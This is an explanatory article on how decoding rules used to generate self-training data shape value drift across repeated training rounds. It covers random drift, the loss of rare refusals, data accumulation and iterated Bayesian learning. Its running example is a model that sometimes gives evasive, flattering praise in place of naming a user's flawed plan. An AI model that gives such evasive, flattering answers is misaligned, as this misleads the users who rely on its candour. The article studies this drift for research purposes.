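# How Decoding Choices in Self-Generated Training Data Affect Value Drift

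## Self-generated training data, decoding rules and value drift

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers first train such models on human writing and then, increasingly, on text generated by models, such as answers to questions, dialogues, documents, and rankings of answers. This text is called self-generated training data when it comes from the model being trained or a predecessor of it. To generate text, a procedure called the decoding rule uses the model's probabilities to choose words. Two or three numbers in a settings file often define this rule, and they affect which of the many things a model could have written end up in the training data, and how often.

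Some of this data shows how a model treats people, what it admits to and what it refuses. If how often these behaviors appear in the data changes, the values that the next model expresses can change too. Value drift is such a change over repeated rounds of generating data and training on it.

Suppose a user has quit her job to start a business and asks a model what it thinks of her plan, which has a serious flaw. The model gives a candid answer 60 percent of the time, naming the flaw, and otherwise gives an evasive one, praising her courage without mentioning the flaw. The developer then collects many of the model's answers to similar questions and trains the next model on them. Whether the next model is also candid 60 percent of the time depends on several things, including the decoding rule.

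### From probabilities to text, and back

Models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. Given a context, the model outputs the probability of each token coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the training text as probable as possible. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that this is maximum likelihood estimation, which fits the model's probabilities to the frequencies in the text.

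The two-answer case makes the point exact. Ignore the wording and count only the type of answer. Let a share f of the training answers be candid, and let q be the probability that the model gives to a candid answer. The average training loss is then

L(q) = −f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q),

and its slope is zero where f/q = (1 − f)/(1 − q), which is to say where q = f. A model that fits data with 70 percent candid answers perfectly will be candid 70 percent of the time, whatever the rate was in the model that wrote them. Fine-tuning, a short further training of an existing model on a comparatively small data set, often stops before a perfect fit. It pulls the probabilities towards the frequencies in the data without always getting there.

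In Aboulalaâ's account, a decoding rule first reshapes the token probabilities and then draws a token from the result. The draw is like a dart landing at random on a line divided into one segment per token, with each segment's length proportional to its token's probability. Most decoding rules change the segment lengths before the dart is thrown.

Suppose the model has begun its answer with "The plan looks" and only four words can follow. "Risky" and "flawed" lead to candid answers, while "exciting" and "original" lead to evasive ones. The table gives the chance of each word as a rounded percentage.

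| Next word | Full sampling | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| risky | 45 | 100 | 62 | 60 | 50 |
| exciting | 30 | 0 | 28 | 40 | 33 |
| flawed | 15 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 17 |
| original | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Full sampling draws each token from the model's unaltered probabilities, while greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Temperature (T) raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature below 1 favours tokens that are already probable, one above 1 evens out the probabilities, and a temperature of 1 changes nothing. Truncation methods drop the less probable tokens and rescale the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*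 (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling because no single k suits every context, since the number of reasonable next words may be one or several hundred.

Two other rules, beam search and best-of-n, have no column because they compare longer stretches of text. Beam search keeps several partial texts and extends each by a token. It then keeps the most probable extensions and repeats, to try to find a highly probable complete text. Best-of-n draws n complete answers and keeps the one a scorer rates highest. The scorer may be a test, a person, a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) or the model that wrote the answers.

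The two candid words in each column total 60, 100, 69, 60 and 67. None of the rules in the table uses the words' meanings. Whether the candid share changes depends only on how probability is distributed across the words, and a different distribution would give different totals.

Developers reshape the probabilities because small chances of error add up over a long answer. In Aboulalaâ's example, implausible tokens together hold 3 percent of the probability at each step. Over a 500-token answer, full sampling is then almost certain to draw at least one of them, and the rest of the answer has to continue from that mistake. Truncation removes this danger, and Aboulalaâ describes nucleus sampling as the default in deployed conversational systems. A developer who collects training answers at the usual settings may therefore be sampling from altered probabilities.

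### The training loop

A round begins with a set of prompts written by people or by a model, as in self-instruct pipelines. The current model answers them under some decoding rule. The developer may then discard, rank or rewrite answers, and trains a model on what remains. That model answers the prompts in the next round.

Developers have to decide whether new answers replace the earlier ones or are added to them. Suppose the first data set is 60 percent candid and the second, of equal size, is 70 percent candid. Training pulls the model towards 70 percent if the second set replaces the first, and towards 65 percent if the two are combined. As data accumulates, each new batch has less influence. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two policies by training series of small language models on children's stories. Error on held-out text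 rose with each round when new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when data accumulated.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that replacement poorly describes the pretraining of leading models, whose corpora grow and still contain the human text. The objection seems right for pretraining, but it is weaker for fine-tuning, where a developer can easily have each model write a fresh and fairly small set of answers about some trait.

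Developers also choose which weights each round starts from. Under restart training, every round begins from the same original weights, so only the data carry anything forward. Under continual training, each round begins from the weights the previous round produced, so a shift can persist even after the developer discards the data that caused it. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour chosen answers over rejected ones. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Traits such as superstitious optimism grew from round to round under continual training, but the growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original weights.

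### Behaviour rates and four outcomes

A behaviour rate is the share of a model's answers that show a given behaviour, measured on a fixed set of prompts. If 240 of 400 answers are candid, the rate is 60 percent. Each round's measurement has to use the same prompts, judge and decoding rule for the rates to be meaningfully comparable. With 400 independent answers and a true rate of 60 percent, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so a change from 60 to 63 percent could easily be due to chance.

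Value drift is a change over rounds in how often a model behaves in ways that express its values. This definition covers only conduct and leaves open whether a model has values in any deeper sense. Drift can be good or bad, so a rise in candour counts as well as a fall. Observing conduct has a practical advantage over asking a model to describe itself, because self-reports correlate only weakly with how people perceive a model's persona, as Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Character Training*. They instead had models adopt one of two traits without naming it, and had a second model infer from the answer which trait the first had chosen.

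The 60/40 model's rate may stay near 60%, which is preservation, or climb to 75%, then 90%, then nearly 100%, which is sharpening. Sharpening moves probability towards the answers that the model already gives most often or that its scorer rates highest. If the scorer rates soothing answers highest, sharpening would instead lower the rate and move the model towards evasion.

A trait can decay in this way only if earlier training has raised it above its rate in the original model. Suppose an earlier fine-tuning raised candour from 20 percent in the original model to 60 percent, and each new round restarts from the original. If training closes only four fifths of the gap between the original rate and the rate in the data, candour falls to 52 percent after the first round and about 46 percent after the second, and it keeps falling toward 20 percent.

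Collapse is a loss of quality or variety. A collapsed model might give every user the same candid paragraph, or stop making sense. Schaeffer and colleagues count eight definitions of "model collapse" in the literature, among them rising error, vanishing variety and the loss of rare cases only. A model can meet one definition without meeting another. For example, a model that still answers candidly 60 percent of the time and evasively 40 percent of the time, but with one stock answer for each, has almost no variety left even though its behaviour rate hasn't changed.

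Roe and colleagues observed all four outcomes when they fine-tuned models to show a trait and then trained successors on the outputs. A mystical, effusive tone held steady for at least 20 rounds when the data sets were large enough. Superstitious optimism grew in a few runs that began from 24 seed examples, but with 26 it fell to near zero by the sixth round. In one of the growing runs, the language model used as a judge rated the final answers close to the maximum for the trait, although they were mostly strings of lucky emojis. That run showed both sharpening and collapse, but measuring only the behaviour rate would have missed the collapse.

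### When the rate moves and the text still reads well

The opposite case is harder to notice. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model of half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. In one version, they gave the model the first 30 tokens of each biography, let it write the rest at temperature 0.9, and trained it on the result for five rounds. After each round, they tested whether the model could pick the right profession from two options for held-out human-written biographies. They measured bias with a gap score based on the difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women in the same profession.

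Over five rounds, the gap grew from 13.18 to 17.92 under restart training and to 19.38 under continual training. Under continual training, nurses drifted further towards women and professors further towards men. Vocabulary variety changed only modestly for most professions. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell from 16.07 to 15.64 under restart training and to 10.55 under continual training. This improvement may be misleading, because Proskurina and colleagues computed perplexity on each round's own training text, and text that a model wrote is easier for its successor to predict.

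Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, fell from 42.14 to 32.08 under continual training but only to 39.14 under restart, which makes the restart run the clearer example of a shift that occurs while the text still looks healthy. The gap did not change steadily. Under restart, it dipped to 14.15 in the third round. In a variant of continual training where the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human ones, it rose to 18.82 by the second round and was back at 13.45 by the fifth, when the MMLU score had fallen to about chance level. Because every training run used temperature 0.9, the experiment shows that such a rate can change, but not whether another decoding rule would have changed it more or less.

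Variety can even increase as a trait grows. In the continual preference runs of Roe and colleagues, the models' output probabilities at first became more spread out as the trait grew, so a developer who checked only for repetitive text would not have noticed a problem.

### Model-written data about character

Developers already train on text of this kind. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, a long statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have. According to the company, Claude uses the constitution to construct data that can be used to train future versions, including material that teaches the constitution, conversations where it might apply, answers in line with its values, and rankings of possible answers.

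*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such data set in detail. As in the dilemma of the woman with the business plan, a user asks for advice in an ethically difficult situation. Claude drafts the prompt, reviews it, and writes an answer under an added instruction to follow the constitution. It then reviews the whole exchange and rewrites the answer to better fit the relevant passage of the constitution. Models trained on the data without that final rewrite misbehaved in 19 percent of test scenarios built to tempt them, compared with about 1 percent for models trained with it. The frequencies of different answers in the training data therefore differ from those that plain sampling from the model would produce, and the difference has large effects. Anthropic has applied the paper's methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

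The effect of the decoding rule is easiest to see in the open pipeline of Maiya and colleagues. They first trained models of up to eight billion parameters towards a persona, such as a loving or a sarcastic assistant. Each model then wrote about its own character, giving 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts, including one that asked for a long encyclopaedia-style biography. They added 2,000 conversations between the model and a copy of itself, which were far more varied in their prose, and found that these reduced the severity of model collapse after fine-tuning. The 10,000 self-descriptions depend on sampling, because greedy decoding would return the same answer each time a prompt was repeated, leaving only ten distinct self-descriptions for training.

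## Full sampling and chance loss

Full sampling is the baseline for judging the other decoding rules, because it has no built-in tendency to raise or lower any behaviour rate. It draws each complete answer with the probability the model assigns to it. For the 60/40 model, the probabilities of all possible candid answers add up to 60 percent, so each sampled answer has a 60 percent chance of being candid. Rules that reshape the token probabilities can change that chance.

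Suppose the model's candour rate is p and the developer collects N answers, of which K turn out to be candid. If the next model copies the frequencies in its data exactly, its rate will be K/N. K behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin, so its average is Np, and the average of K/N is p. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves the same thing for a simple text model that learns only word frequencies: the expected share of any group of words stays the same from one round to the next. (Neutral does not mean good. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote rather poor text under full sampling.)

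The rate stays the same on average across runs, but it drifts within any single run. With 1,000 answers and a rate of 60 percent, the standard deviation of K/N is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. If 615 of the answers happen to be candid, the next model starts from 61.5 percent, with no tendency to return to 60, and the following round adds its own chance deviation.

### The random walk and where it ends

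Population geneticists have studied this process for about a century as the Wright–Fisher model. It works like a jar of N marbles, some red and some blue. You pick one at random, put a new marble of the same colour in a second jar, return the first marble, and repeat until the second jar also holds N. You then fill a third jar from the second in the same way. The proportions change by chance from jar to jar, and once a jar has no red marbles, no later jar will have any. Gene variants in a finite population change in frequency in the same way, which biologists call genetic drift. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) notes that for AI models, the "population" is the sample on which the next model trains. The speed of drift therefore depends on the number of answers in that sample, not on the number of parameters in the model.

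The quantity p(1 − p) measures how mixed the answers are. It is largest at 50/50 and zero when all the answers are of one type, and twice its value is the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ in type. Write p′ for the next round's rate. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

E[p′²] = p² + p(1 − p)/N,

and therefore

E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/N = p(1 − p)(1 − 1/N).

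Each round multiplies the expected mixture by 1 − 1/N. For N = 1,000, it halves after ln 2/(−ln 0.999), or about 693 rounds. Gilestro simulated the process with many types of item rather than two and got results within half a percent of this formula.

The walk can stop only at 0 or 100 percent, because a data set with one type of answer produces a model with one type of answer. If the chance of ending at 100 percent is P, the average final rate is P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P. Because the average stays fixed, P must equal the starting rate of 0.6. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, reach the same result by treating the rate as a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its present state. If 100 developers ran the loop separately from the same 60/40 model, about 60 would end up with a model that is always candid and about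 40 with one that is always evasive, even though no one prefers evasion. The average over the developers would still be 60 percent.

Reaching that ending takes a long time with data sets of a realistic size. Every column of the table except the last starts from the 60/40 model.

| Answers per round (N) | Standard deviation after one round | Standard deviation after ten rounds | Rounds until expected p(1 − p) halves | Chance that a 0.1% behaviour is absent from one round's data |
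|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | 15.1 points | 69 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 4.9 points | 693 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 6,931 | under 0.01% |

Few developers will run hundreds of rounds, so chance has little effect on a common behaviour when each round has thousands of answers. The figures are more useful for testing whether an observed change is too large to be chance. If candour rises from 60 to 75 percent over ten rounds of 1,000 answers, the change is about three standard deviations, and the developer should look for a cause in the decoding rule, the scorer or the training. With 100 answers per round, chance could easily explain the same rise. Repeating the whole loop with different random seeds is a better way to tell chance from bias, because chance scatters the runs around the starting rate, while bias moves their average.

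N must count only the examples that bear on the behaviour being measured. A training set of a million examples may include only 300 answers to people with flawed business plans. Unless the model carries candour over from other kinds of prompt, its candour in these answers will drift at random as fast as expected for N = 300.

### Why rare behaviour is exposed

A behaviour that makes up a share p of the answers is missing from a batch of N with probability (1 − p)^N. If candour appears in 60 percent of answers and N = 1,000, this probability is effectively zero. Suppose instead that one answer in a thousand is a refusal of an unusual harmful request, such as help with secretly altering a relative's medication. The chance that a 1,000-answer data set contains no such refusal is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent.

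If the next model copies frequencies exactly, its rate is then zero and stays there. The probability of loss rises to about 53 percent by the second round and 84 percent by the tenth, according to the formula of Suresh and colleagues. The expected rate remains 0.1 percent, so in the 16 percent of runs that still produce refusals after ten rounds, refusals must make up about 0.6 percent of answers on average. An average over all runs would hide the loss of the behaviour in most of them.

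An item's risk of disappearing falls quickly as its original count rises. Suresh and colleagues also prove that an item with λ occurrences in the original data has at most an e^(−λ/k) probability of being gone by round k. With 50 refusals at the start, the chance of having none after ten rounds is below 1 percent. The time it takes to lose an item grows roughly in proportion to its original count. They conclude that reasonably frequent words would survive a very large number of rounds if models fitted their data nearly perfectly.

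Refusals of this kind are rare in the data because ordinary prompts rarely include the requests that lead to them, even if the model refuses nearly every such request. A developer who measures behaviour on everyday prompts would miss the loss for the same reason.

Chance loss can also remove the rare parts of a common behaviour. Riis ran a neutral loop on a model of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction that predicts each word from the two before it, generating 120,000 tokens in each of ten rounds. Individual words often survived while the rarer two-word contexts vanished. The model then fell back on shorter contexts, and its prose became more generic. By analogy, a model might lose the way it used to respond to a user with a flawed business plan, a sick child and a loan due on Friday, while its overall rate of candour about business plans barely changed.

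Rare forms can disappear for reasons other than chance. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes earlier machine-translation experiments in which the French plural "présidentes", for female presidents, vanished under repeated training, but those systems also systematically favoured frequent forms. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two seven-billion-parameter models for ten rounds on 50,000 passages per round and found that low-frequency variants disappeared first. Their default settings were temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95, which directly make rare text less likely. The order of loss is therefore equally consistent with the neutral theory and with a biased decoding rule.

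### Finite samples, limited capacity and imperfect fitting

All of this assumes a learner that copies frequencies exactly. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) separates three sources of error, and only one of them remains when the learner copies exactly.

Statistical approximation error comes from having a finite number of samples, N. It is the random walk described above, and it disappears as N goes to infinity.

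Functional expressivity error comes from limited model capacity. The paper's example is a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps, which will be wrong however much data there is. Similarly, a small model might be unable to represent "candid when the plan has a serious flaw, encouraging when it doesn't", and instead give every plan the same mixture of candor and encouragement. If the other two errors were absent, this one would arise only in the first round, because later training data would come from a model of the same capacity, and its successor could represent them perfectly.

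Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, including the training objective and the biases of gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights. Unlike sampling error, it may not average out. If training lowers the rate by half a point each round, ten rounds lower it by about five points in every run, and a larger data set doesn't prevent this. A consistent shift like this is one form of the learner's prior.

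Gilestro compared several small trained networks with the exact random walk and found these biases in both directions. Two sequence models gave some probability to items they had never been trained on, so they lost variety more slowly than chance alone predicts. An image model concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster. A language model may therefore still produce an unusual refusal after the last example of it has dropped out of the training data, because the model generalises from other refusals or because its starting weights already make refusal likely. The 37 percent is the chance that the behaviour disappears from the training data, so it only approximates the chance that the model stops showing it.

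In their language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it continue each 64-token passage, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated. Performance fell over nine rounds, but the damage was minor when they kept a random 10 percent of the original data in every round. They generated the text with a five-way beam search, so the experiment does not isolate the sampling error, and the decline is not evidence about full sampling.

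### Keeping the old data

The random walk goes so far because each round's data replaces the last. If the answers instead accumulate in a pool, with N added each round, the newest batch makes up only 1/t of the data in round t. A chance deviation in that batch therefore moves the pooled rate by 1/t of its size, and the batch adds p(1 − p)/(Nt²) to the variance. The total variance stays bounded because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. With 1,000 answers per round, the standard deviation of the 60/40 model's rate levels off at about 2 points. Under replacement, it passes that level in the second round and keeps growing.

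Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same sum in linear regression, where each model fits a line, or its many-dimensional equivalent, to noisy outputs of the previous model. After n rounds, the test error is n times the first-round error under replacement, but at most π²/6 times that error under accumulation. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, worked out the limit for a bell curve. With 100 samples per round, its expected variance settles at about 98 percent of the original when data accumulate, whereas under replacement the variance goes to zero.

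When data accumulate, the survival of a rare behaviour depends on the first batch. A refusal that enters the pool stays there, but if the pool starts with 1,000 model-written answers, there is a 37 percent chance that it never enters. Starting the pool with the original human data removes that risk for any behaviour those data contain.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacement and accumulation at two temperatures in their children's-story experiments. They trained the first model on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model then generated a new data set of equal size, and each new model was trained from a fresh initialisation. For a model with nine million parameters, the loss on held-out stories (lower is better) started at 1.82. Under replacement with full sampling, it rose to 2.39 for the fourth model in the series and 2.91 for the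 tenth. Under replacement at temperature 0.3, it rose to 5.82 and 9.85. Under accumulation, the fourth model's loss was 1.74 with full sampling and 1.75 at temperature 0.3.

The decoding rule greatly affected the loss when each data set replaced the last and barely affected it when the old data stayed. But the loss measures how well a model predicts the original stories, and a behaviour rate could respond differently. If low-temperature answers are 69 percent candid, adding them to the pool raises the pooled rate of candour, though more slowly than replacing the pool would.

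Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might explain part of its advantage. In a control, Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the fully synthetic set grow to the same size as the accumulated one. The fourth model's loss was then 2.18, about a third of the way from 2.39 to 1.74. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the earlier data, including the original stories.

Loss rose under replacement even with full sampling, and chance is probably not the main reason. Another control used only a fifth of the data. In the regression theory, sampling error scales roughly as one over the amount of data, so if chance were the main cause, the rise in loss should have been about five times as large. Instead, the rise went from 0.58 to 0.65. The small models were evidently making errors of fit or capacity that more samples would not have fixed. Full sampling removes the bias of the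 decoding rule but not the learner's own bias, which matters for anyone who treats it as safe.

### How far accumulation helps

Later experiments confirmed the contrast in larger models. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of instruction-following. Loss climbed under replacement but stayed bounded under accumulation. They also tried a policy that needs less compute, in which the pool keeps growing but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. Loss under this policy fell between the other two and usually levelled off. A rare refusal could be missing from one round's sample and appear again in the next, because the pool still holds it.

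Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Dohmatob and colleagues, who hold that collapse generally persists when developers mix real and synthetic data, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites their proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can halt the gains from further training data. The two camps largely measure different things. One asks whether error stays within bounds over many rounds, and the other asks whether it keeps falling as it would with real data alone. Both can be right, and the Gemma experiments gave some support to each. When more than 1,024 real examples were available, adding synthetic ones almost always made the final model worse. For value drift, the first question seems more relevant, because a developer mainly wants to know whether the rate stays near where it was.

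An average can stay bounded while individual skills change. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated synthetic data could reinforce grade-school mathematics skills that were already strong while degrading weakly supported ones. Neutral sampling with exact copying has no such tendency on average, so the pattern suggests a bias somewhere in the pipeline that accumulation did not remove.

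The other remedy is to add fresh answers from the original source in each round. Gilestro calculates that if m such answers join N model-written ones, and m is much smaller than N, the chance that two answers differ eventually settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its value in the source. One original answer per round preserves two thirds of the variety and ten preserve 95 percent, whether N is a thousand or a million. In this theory, variety depends on the number of original answers, not their share of the data. Kazdan and colleagues found that both mattered for test loss in their Gemma experiments, though the number explained more of the variation. Test loss depends on matching the frequency of every answer, which is a stricter requirement than keeping the answers varied.

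Adding ten randomly chosen original answers would do little to preserve a rare refusal. If refusals make up 0.1 percent of the original answers, even a random draw of 1,000 has only a 63 percent chance of including at least one. Choosing examples by topic is far more efficient. When Gilestro divided 1,000 simulated items into ten topics and used all the real data on one topic, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7 percent when the same amount was spread across all ten. But deliberate selection isn't neutral, since adding ten hand-picked refusals to 1,000 sampled answers would raise the share of refusals from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent.

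## The learner's own bias and iterated learning theory

Cognitive scientists studied how a learner's bias builds up over repeated rounds of learning human language before language models wrote any of their own training data. People learn to speak from others who learned the same way, and a form that is slightly easier to learn gains a small advantage each time a new learner picks up the language. This process is called iterated learning, and Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where a chain of learners ends up.

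### A chain of Bayesian learners

In their model, a learner sees some data, such as a list of utterances, settles on a hypothesis about the language behind them, and produces new data from that hypothesis. The next learner sees only the new data. All the learners are alike. Each starts with the same prior, which gives every hypothesis h a probability P(h), and uses Bayes' rule to turn the prior into a posterior after seeing data d:

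P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d).

Here P(d | h) is the probability that hypothesis h would produce the data, and P(d) is that probability averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before it adopts a hypothesis. It need not be a belief or anything innate. It can come from limited memory, experience in other domains or the quirks of a general-purpose learning method, and a neural network's starting weights would also contribute to it.

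To follow the chain, average over the data and keep track of the hypotheses alone. If the previous learner held hypothesis j, the next one adopts i with probability

q(i | j) = Σ_d P(learner picks i | d) P(d | j).

This depends only on the previous hypothesis, so the hypotheses form a Markov chain.

Now suppose each learner draws its hypothesis at random from its posterior, so that a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 70 percent has a 70 percent chance of being the one it adopts. Suppose also that the previous learner's hypothesis has the same distribution as the prior. Its data then have the distribution P(d), and the next learner adopts i with probability

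Σ_d P(i | d) P(d) = Σ_d P(d | i) P(i) = P(i) Σ_d P(d | i) = P(i).

P(d) cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule, and the last sum equals one, so once the hypotheses are distributed according to the prior, they stay that way.

The chain also converges to the prior from any starting point, as long as every hypothesis has a nonzero chance of producing every data set. For each i, take the smallest value of q(i | j) over all possible predecessors j, and let δ be the sum of these values. In each round, with probability δ, the new hypothesis is drawn from a distribution that doesn't depend on what the predecessor held. Once that has happened, the starting point has no influence. The chance that it hasn't happened after t rounds is (1 − δ)^t, which goes to zero as t grows. Because a chain that starts at the prior stays there, a chain that starts anywhere else must converge to the prior too.

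The amount of data each learner hears does not affect where the chain ends up. Griffiths and Kalish simulated learners with 260 possible languages and varied the number of utterances each learner heard from one to ten. Languages lasted longer when learners heard more, but the frequency of each language still roughly matched its prior probability. Statisticians use the same kind of convergence in Gibbs sampling, where they alternate between drawing data and drawing hypotheses to sample from distributions that are hard to compute directly.

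### Two dispositions and one answer

Replace the languages with two dispositions. A learner with the candid disposition gives a candid answer except for an occasional slip, with probability ε, and a learner with the evasive disposition gives an evasive answer with the same exception. The prior is 60 percent for candid and 40 percent for evasive. Each learner sees one answer from its predecessor, adopts a disposition and gives one answer to the next. (The 60 percent is the chance that a learner adopts the candid disposition. A single model that mixes candid and evasive answers 60/40 is a different case, which comes up below.)

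Let ε be 5 percent. After seeing a candid answer, a learner gives the candid disposition a posterior probability of 0.57/0.59, or 97 percent. After an evasive answer, that probability is 0.03/0.41, or 7 percent. If learners draw from these posteriors, a candid learner's successor is evasive with probability 0.079, and an evasive learner's successor is candid with probability 0.118. In the long run, switches in the two directions balance, so the share x of candid learners satisfies 0.079x = 0.118(1 − x), which gives x = 0.6. A chain that starts with an evasive learner has a 53 percent chance of being candid after ten rounds.

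A learner can instead adopt the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) choice. With ε at 5 percent, a MAP learner follows the answer it saw. That answer is misleading one time in twenty, equally often in both directions, so the chain ends at 50/50 and the prior has no effect.

If ε rises to 45 percent, an answer carries hardly any information. The candid disposition has a posterior probability of 65 percent after a candid answer and 55 percent after an evasive one. It is the more probable disposition in both cases, so every MAP learner is candid and the chain ends at 100/0. Learners who draw from the posterior still end at 60/40, and they reach it almost immediately. The outcome for MAP learners switches at an ε of 40 percent, where an evasive answer exactly offsets the prior.

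| What each learner sees | Learner draws from its posterior | Learner takes the MAP choice |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, wrong 5% of the time | 60/40 | 50/50 |
| One answer, wrong 45% of the time | 60/40 | 100/0 |
| One answer, wrong 5% of the time, with half the prompts uninformative | 60/40 | 95/5 |
| Two answers, each wrong 5% of the time | 60/40 | 97.5/2.5 |
| Three answers, each wrong 5% of the time | 60/40 | 50/50 |

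The third row follows Griffiths and Kalish in including observations on which both hypotheses agree. For example, candid and evasive models would both praise a sound business plan. A MAP learner that sees such an answer must rely on the prior alone, so it chooses candour. In the fourth row, the two answers sometimes disagree, and the prior breaks the tie. In the last row, the three answers always have a majority, so the prior again has no effect.

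A MAP learner therefore exaggerates its bias when the data are weak or balanced, but can erase it when the data are clear.

In *Simulating Language*, a lecture series at the University of Edinburgh, Kirby describes how he, Dowman and Griffiths used this contrast in 2007. In their model, a language expresses four meanings, either all with the same regular pattern or with up to four different patterns, and learners have a slight prior bias towards regularity. When learners sampled from the posterior, the distribution of languages ended up matching the prior exactly. For MAP learners, the outcome depended on whether they saw three, six or ten examples, and the strength of the bias did not affect how regular the languages became.

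The third row of the table shows how this can happen. With half the prompts uninformative, priors of 51/49 and 90/10 both lead to 95/5, because a MAP learner breaks ties in favour of candour whenever the prior favours it, by any margin. Kirby concludes that strong universal features of language might come from very weak biases in the people who learn it. The corresponding worry for value drift is that a leaning too slight to notice in one round could dominate after many. The theory allows this only for learners that choose as a MAP learner does.

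### Choosing a hypothesis is not decoding

Griffiths and Kalish distinguish a learning algorithm, which takes a learner from data to a hypothesis, from a production algorithm, which takes it from a hypothesis to new data. For a language model, training is the learning step that sets the weights, and the decoding rule then produces text from those fixed weights. Drawing from the posterior and taking the MAP choice are ways of selecting a hypothesis during learning, so they are not equivalent to full sampling and greedy decoding. A developer can combine any training method with any decoding rule.

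The proof above holds for every production algorithm, provided that P(d | h) in Bayes' rule is the probability with which the predecessor produces the data. If learners correctly accounted for a low temperature, the prior would still reproduce itself. Language-model training does not account for it, because the loss treats every token as an unaltered sample from the distribution to be learned, even when the developer generated the text at temperature 0.5.

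In the two-disposition case, if ε stays at 5 percent but each learner writes its answer at temperature 0.5, with the answer treated as a single token, the real slip rate falls to 0.05²/(0.95² + 0.05²), or about 0.3 percent. The next learner still interprets the answer using the 5 percent rate. Learners who draw from the posterior therefore give evasive answers too little weight and end at 68/32 instead of 60/40. MAP learners still follow the answer and end at 50/50, though much more slowly. The decoding rule thus has its own effect, whose size depends on how the learner learns.

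Temperature controlled the choice of hypothesis in an experiment by Zhu and Griffiths (2024), *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, which ran chains with GPT-4 without changing its weights. In one task, they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the prediction, put it in a fresh prompt, and repeated this for 12 iterations in each of 100 chains. GPT-4 chose each prediction, which served as the hypothesis, at temperature 1, which Zhu and Griffiths picked to match drawing from a posterior. A lower temperature would have moved the chain towards the most probable hypothesis (MAP). GPT-4 didn't generate the data, because the new ages came from the random draw. In a self-training pipeline, the model does generate the data, and temperature affects that step instead.

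### From a disposition to a rate

A real model can be candid 60 percent of the time, so it is more natural to treat each possible rate of candor as a hypothesis. Kirby covers the equivalent case for language, in which learners estimate how often speakers use each of two competing forms. Here too, if each learner draws a rate from its posterior, the distribution of rates over generations converges to the prior.

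A convenient prior for a rate works like a set of imaginary answers that the learner saw before training. Suppose the set contains A answers, a share r of them candid, and the learner then sees N real answers, K of them candid. Its posterior mean is (Ar + K)/(A + N). So in each round, the expected rate moves a fraction A/(A + N) of the way from its current value to r.

Suppose a base model is candid 20 percent of the time and its prior is worth 250 answers. If the 60/40 model's data set has 1,000 answers, the prior makes up one fifth of the combined total, which gives the same decay as the earlier example of incomplete training. After ten rounds, candour falls to about 24 percent. With 10,000 answers per round it would still be at 51 percent, so more data slows the decay but does not stop it. A learner that copies its data exactly has a prior worth zero answers, so its candour changes only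 by chance.

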